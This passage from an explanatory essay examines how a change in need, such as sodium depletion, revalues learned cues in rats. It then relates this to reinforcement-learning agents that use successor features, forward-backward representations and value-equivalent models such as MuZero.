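Cone and colleagues found a different pattern for the cue, which came to evoke dopamine only after extensive experience in which the salt that followed it was rewarding. If the rats had learned about the cue while they had enough sodium, depleting them did not make it evoke dopamine. Once they had learned about it while depleted, it evoked dopamine only when they needed sodium.

The innate evaluator seems able to drive dopamine neurons as soon as a depleted rat tastes salt, but a cue that predicts salt does not have the same effect at first. This would be expected if the dopamine response to a cue came from a cached value. The rats in the lever experiment did not need new experience before approaching the lever, so either their approach did not depend on a burst of dopamine, or the lever produced a burst and the cue used by Cone and colleagues did not.

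The second possibility is hard to dismiss. The groups in the dopamine experiment had only four or five rats, so a weak response could have gone undetected. The procedures also differed, in that Robinson and Berridge used a metal lever that rats could approach and chew, and trained the rats with sugar as well as salt. Their Fos result seems to favour this view, but the ventral tegmental area also contains neurons that do not release dopamine, and neurons can be active without producing the sharp bursts that Cone and colleagues measured.

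The first possibility would require some other signal to make the lever attractive. Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that a shortage of sodium also changes slower processes in the nucleus accumbens, raising dopamine activity there and affecting the brain's natural opioids. These changes could make the region more responsive to information about the lever arriving from elsewhere, without any extra burst of dopamine when the lever appears. This would also explain why the accumbens showed so much Fos.

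Experiments that interfere with dopamine give some support to the idea that rats can want salt without it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* cites earlier work in which destroying the ventral tegmental area, or the dopamine fibres that leave it, did not eliminate salt appetite. But temporarily shutting down the nucleus accumbens reduced how much salt rats drank. *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption* (Sandhu, Fernando and colleagues, 2018) found that exciting dopamine neurons made mice with a strong salt appetite drink less salt. The effect was rapid and reversible, and the stimulation was not unpleasant in itself.

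But these experiments mostly measured drinking. When the ventral pallidum was silenced, rats lost much of their interest in a place associated with salt but still drank salt eagerly. A rat without dopamine might likewise drink salt when it found some but ignore the lever.

### How a need selects the right cue

Dopamine responses to cues can change quickly when the need is familiar. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sugar water, then recorded dopamine release while the rats chose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just filled up on. After the rats had filled up on food, it rose for sugar water.

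The preprint *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) examined how individual dopamine neurons respond to cues. Eleven mice learned that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. Hungry mice earned a reward on 68% of food trials but 29% of water trials, and thirsty mice showed almost exactly the reverse.

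The dopamine neurons followed the same pattern. When the mice were hungry, the neurons' combined response to the food tone was about 1.6 times their response to the water tone. When the mice were thirsty, the response to the water tone was about 1.9 times the response to the food tone.

In hungry mice, 72% of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to both the food tone and the water tone, as did 62% in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other.

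Mamaligas and colleagues then took mice that had eaten and drunk as much as they liked and made them artificially hungry by activating AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that normally become active when an animal has not eaten. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05 standard deviations, more than in naturally hungry mice. The response to the water tone did not change reliably.

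If hunger only made the dopamine neurons more excitable, it should have increased their response to both tones, because largely the same neurons respond to both. The brain must therefore combine hunger with information about which tone means food before the signal reaches these neurons, or in the connections that lead to them. A cached value alone could not make the effect of hunger specific to the food tone.

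Hormones that signal a sodium shortage act on several parts of the brain. Robinson and Berridge report that aldosterone acts on neurons in the central amygdala and in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem that receives taste signals. Another hormone, angiotensin II, acts on the subfornical organ, which also helps control thirst. A shortage could therefore affect both the first stages of taste processing and forebrain regions that process learned cues. None of the recordings shows in which of these places a predicted taste of salt acquires its new value.

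The artificial hunger experiment also cannot show that this happens without learning about the outcome in the new state. Mamaligas and colleagues trained their mice while both food and water were restricted, so the mice had often eaten when hungry and drunk when thirsty. Activating the AgRP neurons could have called up values the mice had learned while hungry. In the sodium experiment by Cone and colleagues, rats learned about the cue before they ever needed salt, and their dopamine response to it did not change immediately.

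## Theory: which wants a learned model allows an evaluator to redirect

The circuit that assigns a new value to a predicted taste of salt can use only the information that reaches it, wherever in the brain it is. This limits which wants a change in need can redirect, however good the evaluator's rules are.

### Two cues with the same prediction

Let p(cue) stand for everything the learned model passes to the evaluator about a cue, and n for the need state. If the evaluator has no other source of information, the cue's value V depends on these two things alone:

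V(cue) = f(p(cue), n)

Suppose two cues, A and B, produce the same prediction, so that p(A) = p(B). Then V(A) = V(B) in every need state, whatever f is, because f has the same inputs for both cues. Even an evaluator with a perfect rule for what to want when sodium runs low could not apply it to one cue without applying it to the other.

Suppose one lever is followed by very salty water and another by bitter quinine, and a rat remembers both outcomes only as a nasty taste. When the rat runs short of sodium, its evaluator can make both levers more attractive or neither. The same is true of any two cues with equal cached values, or with memories that defocusing has blurred into one.

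The argument also works in reverse. If a change in need alters the response to one cue but not another, and the evaluator could distinguish the cues only through the predictions, then the predictions must differ. By this reasoning, Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats that had earned sodium must have stored something different from those that had earned potassium. The difference need not have been saltiness, since any difference the evaluator could use would have had the same effect.

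The argument assumes that the evaluator has no direct access to the outcome. A rat with salt water on its tongue does not need to predict the taste, and a rat that can smell food behind a flap may not need to remember what the food is. The evaluator may also respond to the cue itself, as it would to the smell of a cat. In these cases, two cues can have different values even if the learned model makes identical predictions from them.

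A cached value alongside the evaluator can also make a uniform change look selective. Suppose the rat adds the cached value to the evaluator's output, and the cached values are −2 for lever A and −1 for lever B. If a new need raises the evaluator's output from 0 to 1.5 for both levers, the totals become −0.5 for lever A and 0.5 for lever B. The rat now approaches only B, although the evaluator's output rose equally for both. To rule this out, experimenters need cues that were equally attractive or repellent before the need changed.

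The predictions must also stay the same throughout. Tasting the outcome again can change them, and so can moving closer, if a lever evokes only a vague idea from across the cage but a particular taste from nearby. A noisy evaluator might also favour one cue on a single trial, but it could not do so consistently.

An evaluator can assign the same value to two different predictions if it doesn't respond to the difference between them. Lopez and colleagues' rats could tell which action earned which drink, but they adjusted their behavior only if they had already tasted the drinks in the relevant need state.

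### A state factor that changes a learned value

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* starts from an ordinary cached value, which combines the reward that comes next with the rewards expected after it:

V(cue) = r + γV(next cue)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The model adjusts r by a factor κ (kappa), which represents the state of the body and brain. When that state has not changed since training, κ equals 1 and the cached value stays the same. Appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1.

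The model has two versions. One multiplies the reward by κ, and the other adds the logarithm of κ to it. Multiplication suits cases such as hunger, which makes good food better. It cannot explain the salt lever, because κ is always positive and multiplying by it leaves a negative reward negative. Adding the logarithm of κ can make a negative reward positive.

A negative κ would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference too. If a rat dislikes three salt solutions, the strongest most of all, multiplying their values by a negative number would make the strongest its favourite. The paper argues that when a whole group of options changes from bad to good, the least bad option usually remains the best. Adding the same amount to each value preserves that order.

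In the paper's simulations, the fully learned value is 1.3 for a pleasant outcome and −1.3 for an unpleasant one, and κ goes as high as 5 (ln 5 ≈ 1.61). The table applies these numbers to Robinson and Berridge's three levers, using 0 for the lever that predicted nothing.

| Lever | Value before depletion | Every value multiplied by 5 | 1.61 added to every value | 1.61 added to the salt lever only |
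|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −1.3 | −6.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sugar | 1.3 | 6.5 | 2.91 | 1.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |

Multiplying every value makes the salt lever more repellent. Adding to every value makes it attractive, but also more than doubles the value of the sugar lever and makes the meaningless lever more attractive than the sugar lever was before. Robinson and Berridge found no increase for either the sugar lever or the meaningless lever.

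A larger κ would not help, because it would add the same amount to every lever and leave the salt lever 2.6 below the sugar lever. Yet in Tindell and colleagues' recordings, the response to the salt cue after depletion equalled or exceeded the response to the sugar cue.

The paper avoids this problem by giving each appetite its own κ, which acts on the relevant reward and its cues. Different cues can therefore have different values of κ at the same time, as in the last column of the table. The paper allows for some spillover between appetites, noting that some people addicted to cocaine also become hypersexual. But it does not explain how the brain matches each κ to the right cues, and it lists this "specificity problem" among the challenges for future models.

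Dayan and Berridge explain that solving this problem would require the brain to know which reward a cue predicts and to account for the need state in which it learned the cue's value. If two rats are tested while short of sodium, the one trained while short of sodium needs no adjustment to the cue's value, but the one trained with plenty of sodium needs a large one. The brain must also separate the immediate reward from later ones and know which situation comes next. They conclude that this information amounts to a model of the world, which cached values were supposed to make unnecessary.

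Immediate and later rewards need to be separated because κ changes only the immediate one. Suppose a light comes before a lever, and the lever comes before sugar worth 1. With γ at 0.9 and κ at 3, multiplying by κ raises the lever's value from 1 to 3, but the light's value stays at 0.9. No immediate reward follows the light, so the model calculates the light's value from the lever's old cached value.

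An experiment described in the same paper fits this prediction. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first cue. Amphetamine, or lasting changes caused by earlier doses of it, instead strengthened their response to the second cue, starting the first time the rats encountered it in the new state. The paper acknowledges that this supports the model only if the first cue carries the most information about the sugar and the second evokes the most wanting. If so, this may also help explain why animals adjust less to cues that are further from an outcome.

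Multiplication could explain the neurons' response to the salt cue only if the cue already had at least a slightly positive value. The paper also considers whether wanting could have risen from zero rather than from a negative value, since firing rates cannot fall below zero, but zero multiplied by any κ is still zero.

### Several attributes, each tied to its own need

The kappa model needs addition because it gives each outcome a single reward value. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, divide that value into several attributes and multiply each by a separate need. Salt water, for example, provides sodium but may also provide too much. The value of a drink is then

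V = κ(sodium) × r(sodium) + κ(excess) × r(excess)

In their example, moderate salt water scores 0.5 for sodium and 0 for excess, while strong salt water scores 1 for sodium and −1 for excess. The weight on excess stays at 2. Sugar has its own attribute and its own need, which does not change. The last row of the table extends their example to an even greater need for sodium.

| Weight on sodium | Moderate salt water | Strong salt water | Sugar water |
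|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much sodium) | −0.5 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |

The strong solution changes from bad to good without an added log κ, and the value of sugar stays the same because sugar contributes nothing to the sodium attribute. Smith and Read reject an earlier model, OpAL, as a complete explanation because in it the overall level of dopamine changes the weight on every positive attribute at once, so a shortage of sodium would make sugar more attractive too.

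With these numbers, the strong solution becomes attractive when the weight on sodium exceeds 2, and the rat prefers it to the moderate one when the weight exceeds 4. Smith and Read acknowledge that experiments have not shown this switch in preference. They suggest that a living animal's need for sodium may never become great enough to produce it. This is possible, but the model's success then depends partly on where they set the limit on that need.

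They also multiply each attribute by the strength of the cue. If nothing reminds the rat of the moderate solution, that solution has a value of 0 however much the rat needs sodium, and the rat chooses the strong solution, worth 1 in the third row. An outcome that the rat has encoded therefore cannot attract it unless a cue links that outcome to the present situation.

The published version, *Modeling incentive salience in Pavlovian learning more parsimoniously* (2022), compares the multiple-attribute model with the kappa model on two datasets and finds that they predict the outcomes equally well. The reason to prefer the multiple-attribute model is therefore that it covers all the cases with one rule. Smith and Read leave open what the second attribute is. It could be the danger of too much sodium in the blood, the loss of water, or an innate disgust at very strong salt.

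Their model requires the rat to store only one number for each need, as in *Reward Bases*, rather than a full sensory memory. But the rat must record the sodium score during training, when the salt water is unpleasant overall. If it stored only the total, and the weight on sodium was 1 at the time, the strong solution would have left a memory of −1, which could equally have come from a drink with no sodium.

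van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, derive the benefit and the cost from a single quantity. They assume that an animal has an ideal level of each resource, and that being away from this level becomes rapidly worse as the distance grows. Let m be the shortfall from the ideal and r the amount that a drink provides. Their definition then gives the drink a value of

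V = mr − r²/2

The first term is the benefit of reducing the shortfall, and the second is a penalty that grows faster than the amount consumed. Suppose a moderate drink has r = 1 and a strong one has r = 2. With no shortfall (m = 0), their values are −0.5 and −2, so both are unpleasant, the strong one more so. With m = 3, their values are 2.5 and 4. The strong drink becomes good once m exceeds 1, and the rat prefers it once m exceeds 1.5.

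An evaluator that calculates the penalty itself needs only the predicted amount of sodium, r. If the evaluator can only compute a weighted sum of attributes, the learned model must supply both r and r². So the number of features an animal must store depends partly on what its evaluator can compute.

For learning, van Swieten and Bogacz mostly use the simpler approximation V = mr. In their rule, the animal learns an estimate of r at a speed proportional to m². They set m to 0.2 for a rat with nearly enough sodium and 2 for a depleted one, so the first rat learns a hundred times more slowly. This reproduces Cone and colleagues' finding that a salt cue evoked little dopamine in rats that had learned about it while they had enough sodium, even when they were later depleted.

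They argue that the additive version of the kappa model does not fit this result. If the salt cue has a learned value of −1, raising κ from 1 to 3 moves it to about 0.1, but the measured dopamine response stayed close to baseline in both states. This is evidence against addition as an explanation of the dopamine response, but not as an explanation of the rats' approach to the lever, which changed at once.

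Their own rule has the opposite problem. If rats learn almost nothing about salt when they have enough sodium, they would have had little memory of it to revalue later. The rule could explain their response to the lever only if m was clearly negative during training, meaning the rats had too much sodium. At m = −1, learning would be 25 times faster than at m = 0.2, and the same estimate of r would make the lever repellent before depletion and attractive afterwards. But the rats appear to have had ordinary sodium levels, so their knowledge of the salt more likely came from a learning process that does not depend on need in this way.

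### Successor features

The multiple-attribute model covers an outcome that immediately follows a cue. Successor features extend this to everything the cue predicts, including later events. They grew out of the successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993. Dayan and Berridge place that representation between cached values and full planning.

Let φ (phi) be a list of numbers describing the features of what happens at each step, such as how salty and how sweet it is. The successor features of a cue, written ψ (psi), are the expected sum of these lists over the steps that follow it, with later steps counting for less:

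ψ(cue) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

Now suppose the reward at each step equals w · φ, where w is a list of weights set by the animal's needs. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken out of the sum:

V(cue) = w(need) · ψ(cue)

The animal can learn ψ by the same trial-by-trial method it uses for cached values, except that it keeps a separate running prediction for each feature. On each trial, it compares the features it expected with those that occurred.

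For the lever experiment, let the first number be saltiness and the second sweetness. The salt lever then has ψ = (1, 0) and the sugar lever has ψ = (0, 1). Before depletion the weights are (−2, 2), so the salt lever is worth −2 and the sugar lever 2. Depletion changes only the weight on saltiness, making the weights (2, 2), so both levers are now worth 2. What the rat learned about the levers stays the same. The lever that predicts nothing has ψ = (0, 0), so it is worth 0 whatever the weights are.

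This approach also works without information about the rat's state during training, which the kappa model requires. The features describe the outcome and not how good it was, so the current need alone determines the weights.

The successor-feature model and the kappa model make different predictions about distant cues. If a light comes one step before the salt lever and γ is 0.9, the light has ψ = (0.9, 0). Its value changes from −1.8 to 1.8 as soon as the rat is depleted, whereas in the kappa model it would not change. Animals usually adjust less to distant cues, which suggests that their brains do not use long-range successor features, or that the evaluator does not receive the more distant predictions. The second possibility resembles Byrnes's explanation.

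Successor features also leave out whether features occur together. One lever might deliver either a salty drink or a sweet one, each half the time, while another delivers a drink that is both salty and sweet half the time and nothing otherwise. Both have ψ = (0.5, 0.5), so an animal that needed the two tastes together could not tell from ψ which lever to choose. No change of weights would help, by the same-prediction argument. The model would need a third feature for drinks that are both salty and sweet.

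Another limit is that ψ depends on what the animal usually does. Robinson and Berridge's rats received the salt water however they behaved, so they learned what followed the lever even if they avoided it. Suppose instead that the salt water was behind a door that a rat had learned never to open. Its usual behaviour near the door would not lead to salt, so its ψ would contain almost none, and a new need for sodium would not make the door attractive. The rat would need a separate prediction of what follows opening the door.

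An animal with a full model of the world can avoid this by working out what would happen after each possible action. It can also adjust if the world changes, for example if it learns elsewhere that the salt lever now delivers sugar. Successor features store only the sums, so an animal that relies on them would have to relearn them for every cue affected.

But a full model does not by itself supply the value of salt in a new need state. Dayan and Berridge point out that all the rats' memories of very salty water were unpleasant, so looking further ahead would only have led to more unpleasant memories. Their planning formula assumes that the brain already knows, without learning, what each outcome is worth in the new state. In terms of successor features, the animal still needs the right weights, w.

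### How wrong the value can be

The features in a learned model rarely capture everything that matters. Let δ (delta) be the part of the reward that they miss, so that

reward = w · φ + δ

The true value of a cue is then

V = w · ψ + expected value of δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + …

No single δ can be larger in size than max|δ|, the largest that can occur. The size of the error is therefore at most max|δ| × (1 + γ + γ² + …). The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − γ), which gives

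|V − w · ψ| ≤ max|δ| / (1 − γ)

This holds when the animal keeps to the same behaviour, or *policy*, and has learned ψ exactly for it. Mistakes in ψ would add further error.

If the features miss at most 0.1 of the reward at each step, the error is at most 1 when γ is 0.9 and at most 10 when γ is 0.99. A small omission can therefore produce a large error in an animal that looks far ahead. The error reaches its maximum only if the features miss the full 0.1 in the same direction at every step. In the lever experiment, each cue predicted a single squirt, so the error could not have exceeded the part of that squirt's reward that the features missed.

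The errors also affect a choice only if they are large compared with the difference between the options. If each value is wrong by at most 1, the animal will choose correctly between two options whose true values differ by more than 2. If they differ by less, the animal may overvalue the worse option and undervalue the better one by enough to reverse the choice.

The missing part, δ, can be zero in one need state and large in another. The rat that remembers salt and quinine only as a nasty taste represents both with the single feature φ = 1. If each is worth −2 while the rat has enough sodium, a weight of −2 fits both perfectly and δ is zero. After depletion, salt is worth 2 and quinine is still worth −2. The best weight is then 0, which leaves an error of 2 for each, because any other weight makes one of the errors larger than 2.

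The model predicted the rewards before depletion without error, and a more detailed memory would have done no better, so nothing in those rewards would have revealed the problem. A learned model can therefore be adequate for an animal's past needs but lack the one distinction that a new need makes important.

### How a proxy takes over

When the model lacks the feature that matters, the evaluator may put weight on another that usually accompanies it. Suppose an animal has encountered ten foods, five of which taste salty. Only four of the ten contain sodium, and all four are salty. The reward is 1 for a food with sodium and 0 for one without.

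If saltiness is the only feature available, the weight that minimizes the average squared error is 4/5, or 0.8. The evaluator values every salty food at 0.8 and every other food at 0. It therefore undervalues each of the four foods with sodium by 0.2 and overvalues the salty food without sodium by 0.8. The mean squared error is

(4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.08

An evaluator that ignored saltiness and gave every food the average reward of 0.4 would have an error of 0.24, three times the error of this fit. But no weight on saltiness can give the sodium-free salty food its correct value of 0 without also giving 0 to the four foods the animal needs.

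Now suppose the animal moves somewhere with ten similar foods, but none of the five salty ones contains sodium. The evaluator still values each salty food at 0.8, and the mean squared error becomes

(5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.32

The error has quadrupled, although the weight, the animal's sense of taste and its predictions of saltiness have not changed. Giving every food 0.4 would now produce an error of 0.16, so using saltiness is now worse than ignoring it.

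The average over all ten foods also understates the error when the animal acts on these values, because the animal chooses the salty foods and all the errors are among those. Even in the original place, the mean squared error for the salty foods alone is 0.16, twice the figure for all ten.

Repeated choices make the mistake larger. If the animal returns at every step to a salty-tasting food that contains no sodium, and γ is 0.9, the evaluator predicts a total value of 0.8/(1 − 0.9), or 8. The true value is 0. The error of 8 is the largest the general limit allows, because the evaluator makes its biggest possible mistake at every step.

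Adding the missing feature solves the problem if the evaluator also learns to use it. With both features in the model, a weight of 0 on saltiness and 1 on sodium fits the ten original foods perfectly. The one salty food without sodium shows which feature produces the reward.

If all five salty foods had contained sodium, the two features would always have appeared together, and weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would have fitted equally well. After the move, the first would give every sodium-free salty food a value of 1, the second 0 and the third 0.5. So even if a model encodes the right feature and links it to the right cues, the evaluator can still pursue the proxy when its past experience never distinguished the two.

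### Weights that evolution sets

In these calculations, someone fits the weights to a list of foods. An animal can do something similar through incentive learning. But a rat that wants salt during its first shortage has had no chance to fit a weight for that state. If its evaluator is innate, evolution set the weight by favouring ancestors that sought a salty taste when they lacked sodium.

The weight therefore reflects how often saltiness accompanied sodium where those ancestors lived, and it does not change when an experimenter offers the rat lithium chloride instead.

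Evolution also does not minimize squared error. If missing a source of sodium could kill an animal, while eating a useless salty food did it little harm, natural selection could favour a weight well above 0.8. A strong attraction to a poor proxy might then benefit the animal on average, even though it led the animal to many useless foods.

Evolution could prepare rats for the taste of sodium, but not for metal levers, which their ancestors never encountered. The learned model can connect a lever to this taste, and the innate weight on the taste then applies to the lever too. This works only if the prediction reaches the evaluator in a form it already responds to.

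The circuits involved may be simple. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill (1982) in which rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still revalued what they had learned about salt when they developed a salt appetite. Dayan and Berridge suggest that evolution may have built such revaluation into deeper parts of the brain for an animal's most basic needs, but they leave open which outcomes these circuits can revalue.

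## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that the experimenter defines. The experimenter can change the agent's evaluator by defining a new reward while keeping everything the agent has learned, whereas experimenters who change an animal's evaluator can't be sure that its learned model has stayed the same. The experimenter can then compare the agent with one trained on the new reward.

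### Successor features with changing rewards

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test of this kind. They compare changing the weights on an agent's features to the way hunger and thirst change how much an animal wants food and water. Their agent moved through four rooms and picked up objects on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, each of the three classes of object received a new random reward between −1 and 1. Across 250 tasks, objects worth collecting in one task were often worth avoiding in the next.

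The agents with successor features earned more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused its old behaviour in a simpler way. That agent earned about twice as much as one that relied on ordinary cached values. But the agents kept learning during each task, so the scores reflect both immediate revaluation and fast relearning.

In one version, the experimenters supplied features that predicted the rewards exactly. In others, the agent learned its features from the first 20 tasks, and it reached good performance even sooner. Those 20 tasks gave the three classes many different combinations of rewards, so useful features had to distinguish the classes. If two classes had always had the same reward, a single feature for both would have predicted the rewards just as well, and the agent could not have told the two classes apart later.

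Barreto and colleagues also trained a simulated robotic arm to reach four of 12 targets. As it learned these, it got better at reaching the other eight too. They scored it against DQN, a standard learning agent trained on each target separately, and on the four training targets the arm came close to the best possible result. However, the experimenters had supplied the arm's features, which were the distances to all 12 targets. The arm could therefore use a feature for a new purpose, but the experiment does not show that it would have learned the feature by itself.

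Successor features depend on how the agent usually behaves, so a rat that never opened a door would not predict the salt behind it. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the policy that the agent learned for each earlier task. Given new reward weights, the agent calculates how much reward each old policy would now get and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. This helps the agent find the salt only if at least one old policy went through the door.

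They also proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose by relying on old policies:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the maximum size of the feature list, d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest ones the agent has trained on, and ε is the error in its value estimates. With γ at 0.9, φ_max at 1 and no estimation error, changing one weight by 0.1 leaves the agent's return at most 2 below the best possible. When the weight on saltiness goes from −2 to 2, as in the salt-lever example, the limit is 80. But if each step is either salty, sweet or neither, with rewards between −2 and 2, the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 40. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a complete reversal of value, although the agent might still handle one well.

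The follow-up paper *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, 2019) extended the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not an exact weighted sum of the features. It also showed that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features.

### Agents trained before any reward exists

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed *forward-backward representations*, a way to learn features without any reward. The agent trains two networks together on a record of how its world changes as it acts. One network summarizes where an action leads in the long run, and the other describes each state, or situation, the agent might reach. Multiplying their outputs gives an estimate of how often the agent will be in that state. When the experimenter specifies a reward, the agent multiplies each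 state's description by that state's reward and averages the results. It uses this average as the weights on its features and can then act at once, without planning.

Touati and Ollivier proved that with perfect training this produces the best possible behaviour for any reward. In practice the networks have a limited number of features, and the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

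*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared this method with ten kinds of successor features. The agents first learned from recordings without rewards, then faced 13 tasks, such as reaching goals in a maze or making a simulated walker, cheetah or four-legged robot run, jump or flip. The paper judged the agents against TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm trained on the same recordings with each task's reward included.

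Forward-backward agents averaged 81% of TD3's score. The next best method averaged 74%, using learned features that change gradually over time but differ across the environment as a whole. The other methods did well on some tasks and poorly on others.

In the maze, several methods failed even though the agent's position, given by the coordinates x and y, fully described its state. Touati and colleagues explain that an evaluator limited to weighted sums can produce only rewards of the form ax + by. Such a reward rises steadily in one direction and is highest at an edge, so this evaluator could not use the encoded position to make a spot in the middle the most valuable.

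They show with a simpler example how much the form matters. Suppose n places lie around a ring, numbered s = 0 to n − 1, and the features of place s are cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n). To send the agent to place g, the experimenter can use g's own features as the weights. The reward at s is then

cos(2πs/n) cos(2πg/n) + sin(2πs/n) sin(2πg/n) = cos(2π(s − g)/n)

This is highest at g and falls with distance on either side, so an agent with these features can reach any place on the ring. The two features contain no more information than the place's number, but a weighted sum can use them.

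Touati and colleagues also describe an earlier agent that saw whole images but whose state descriptions used only its position. It could respond to any reward that depended on position, however complicated. But two states at the same position would have had identical descriptions, so no weights could have made it prefer, for example, to face north at a given position.

### Missing features and badly chosen weights

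When the features leave out what a new reward depends on, the agent may have no reason to prefer one option to another. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* that in the extreme case, the agent's best approximation of the reward is zero everywhere. The rat that remembered salt and quinine only as a nasty taste was in this position, because its best weight after depletion was 0.

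Many failures are less extreme, and some occur because the weights don't select the best behaviour the agent has learned. Sikchi and colleagues kept the trained policies fixed and adjusted only the agents' weights as they practised each new task, although one of their two methods also trained a small network to estimate the part of the reward that the features missed. Across 64 tasks, performance rose by 10–40% after a few tens of attempts, so the agents had already learned better behaviour than their original weights selected. The improvement required practice with the new reward, which makes it closer to incentive learning than to the instant change in the salt-lever experiment.

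In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) improved the weights without any practice. Agents usually choose the weights that minimize the average squared error in the predicted reward. If only a few states are valuable, this average mostly reflects the many other states, and the agent may badly underestimate the valuable ones. Tu and colleagues start from the usual weights and adjust them to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high- and low-reward states, while keeping the predictions close to the originals. The adjustment takes about a second.

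The experiments covered five ways of learning features on nine tasks in which simulated robots had to reach a goal or move objects. With the learned model frozen, the new weights raised the average success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%. For one set of features, the success rate was 31.1% with the usual weights and 39.1% with the new ones, compared with 37.7% for an agent trained directly to reach goals. The directly trained agent was still better at some tasks that involved moving objects.

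In another test, Tu and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of features for one of the navigation tasks.

| Number of features | Success with usual weights | Success with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

With 500 features, the same frozen model succeeded either 9.2% or 79.6% of the time, depending only on the weights. Someone who saw only the 9.2% result might conclude that the model had no useful representation of the goal. The exact figures are uncertain, since each is an average of three runs and the runs with the largest models varied widely, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the difference.

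After 20 practice attempts per task, the two practice methods of Sikchi and colleagues averaged 20.8% and 27.7%, both below the 28.7% that the usual weights achieved with no practice. Sikchi and colleagues had allowed up to 300 attempts and used different tasks, so these results do not directly contradict theirs.

Better weights did not always help. In one maze task with image input, the success rate stayed at or near 0% for all five sets of features with both kinds of weights. The success rates alone cannot show whether the features failed to distinguish the goal or the agent never learned the movements needed to reach it.

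### What the training objective keeps

An agent usually learns to represent information that helps it make the predictions it is trained on. Suppose one door leads to a red room and another to a blue room, and neither room contains any reward. An agent trained to predict only reward and value could learn a model in which both doors lead to the same room, and all its predictions would be correct. If the experimenter later put a reward in the red room, the agent couldn't use this model to work out which door to choose.

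Grimm and colleagues made this idea precise in 2020 by defining *value equivalence*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes. They start from a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next state for every policy and value function in those sets.

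In the example, the true model and the merged model are equivalent if every value function in the set gives the red and blue rooms the same value. They stop being equivalent if the set also includes a function that gives the red room a value of 1 and the blue room 0. With γ at 0.9, the true model then predicts 0.9 for the red door and 0 for the blue one, while the merged model must predict the same number for both. As the sets grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, and in the limit only the true model is left. A model trained on value can therefore learn a great deal about the world if it trains on enough different values. The first 20 tasks given to the agent in the four rooms had this effect on a small scale.

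MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and Atari video games, learns its model in this way. Its predictions are trained to match targets for reward, value and choice of action, but there is no target for what the next state should look like. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up to the work of Grimm and colleagues, uses MuZero as its main example. The paper narrows the requirement to the actual values of particular policies, which fits MuZero's training more closely.

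Such a model could have trouble with a new reward even if it distinguished every state. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model generalizes poorly when evaluating policies it did not encounter in training. MuZero partly compensates by favouring actions that its learned policy recommends, for which the model is more accurate. A new reward often calls for unfamiliar behaviour, so this weakness should matter more after the reward changes. The learned policy would also direct the search toward actions that suited the old reward. These last two points are inferences, because the paper's results concern unfamiliar policies, not changed rewards.

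A value-trained network may also keep details it doesn't need. It receives the whole image as input, and training does not necessarily erase a room's colour just because colour has never affected the reward. An experimenter could test this directly by freezing MuZero's model after training and checking whether a small additional network can recover the room's colour from the model's predicted states. They could then reward one colour and see whether planning with the frozen model leads the agent to a room of that colour.

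Training a model to predict or reproduce its observations makes it more likely to keep such details, but doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can use them. The methods Touati and colleagues compared included one that learned features for reconstructing the agent's current state and another that predicted the next state. The second did well with the walker and the cheetah, but both failed in the maze. An agent that simulates possible futures and applies the new reward to each predicted state would not need the reward to be a weighted sum of features, but Touati and colleagues note that this takes heavy computation for every new reward.

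Another method learned features by inferring the agent's action from the states before and after it. These features tend to capture what the agent controls. They could leave out the colour of a light that changed by itself, and the agent would then be unable to respond if that colour later determined where the reward was.

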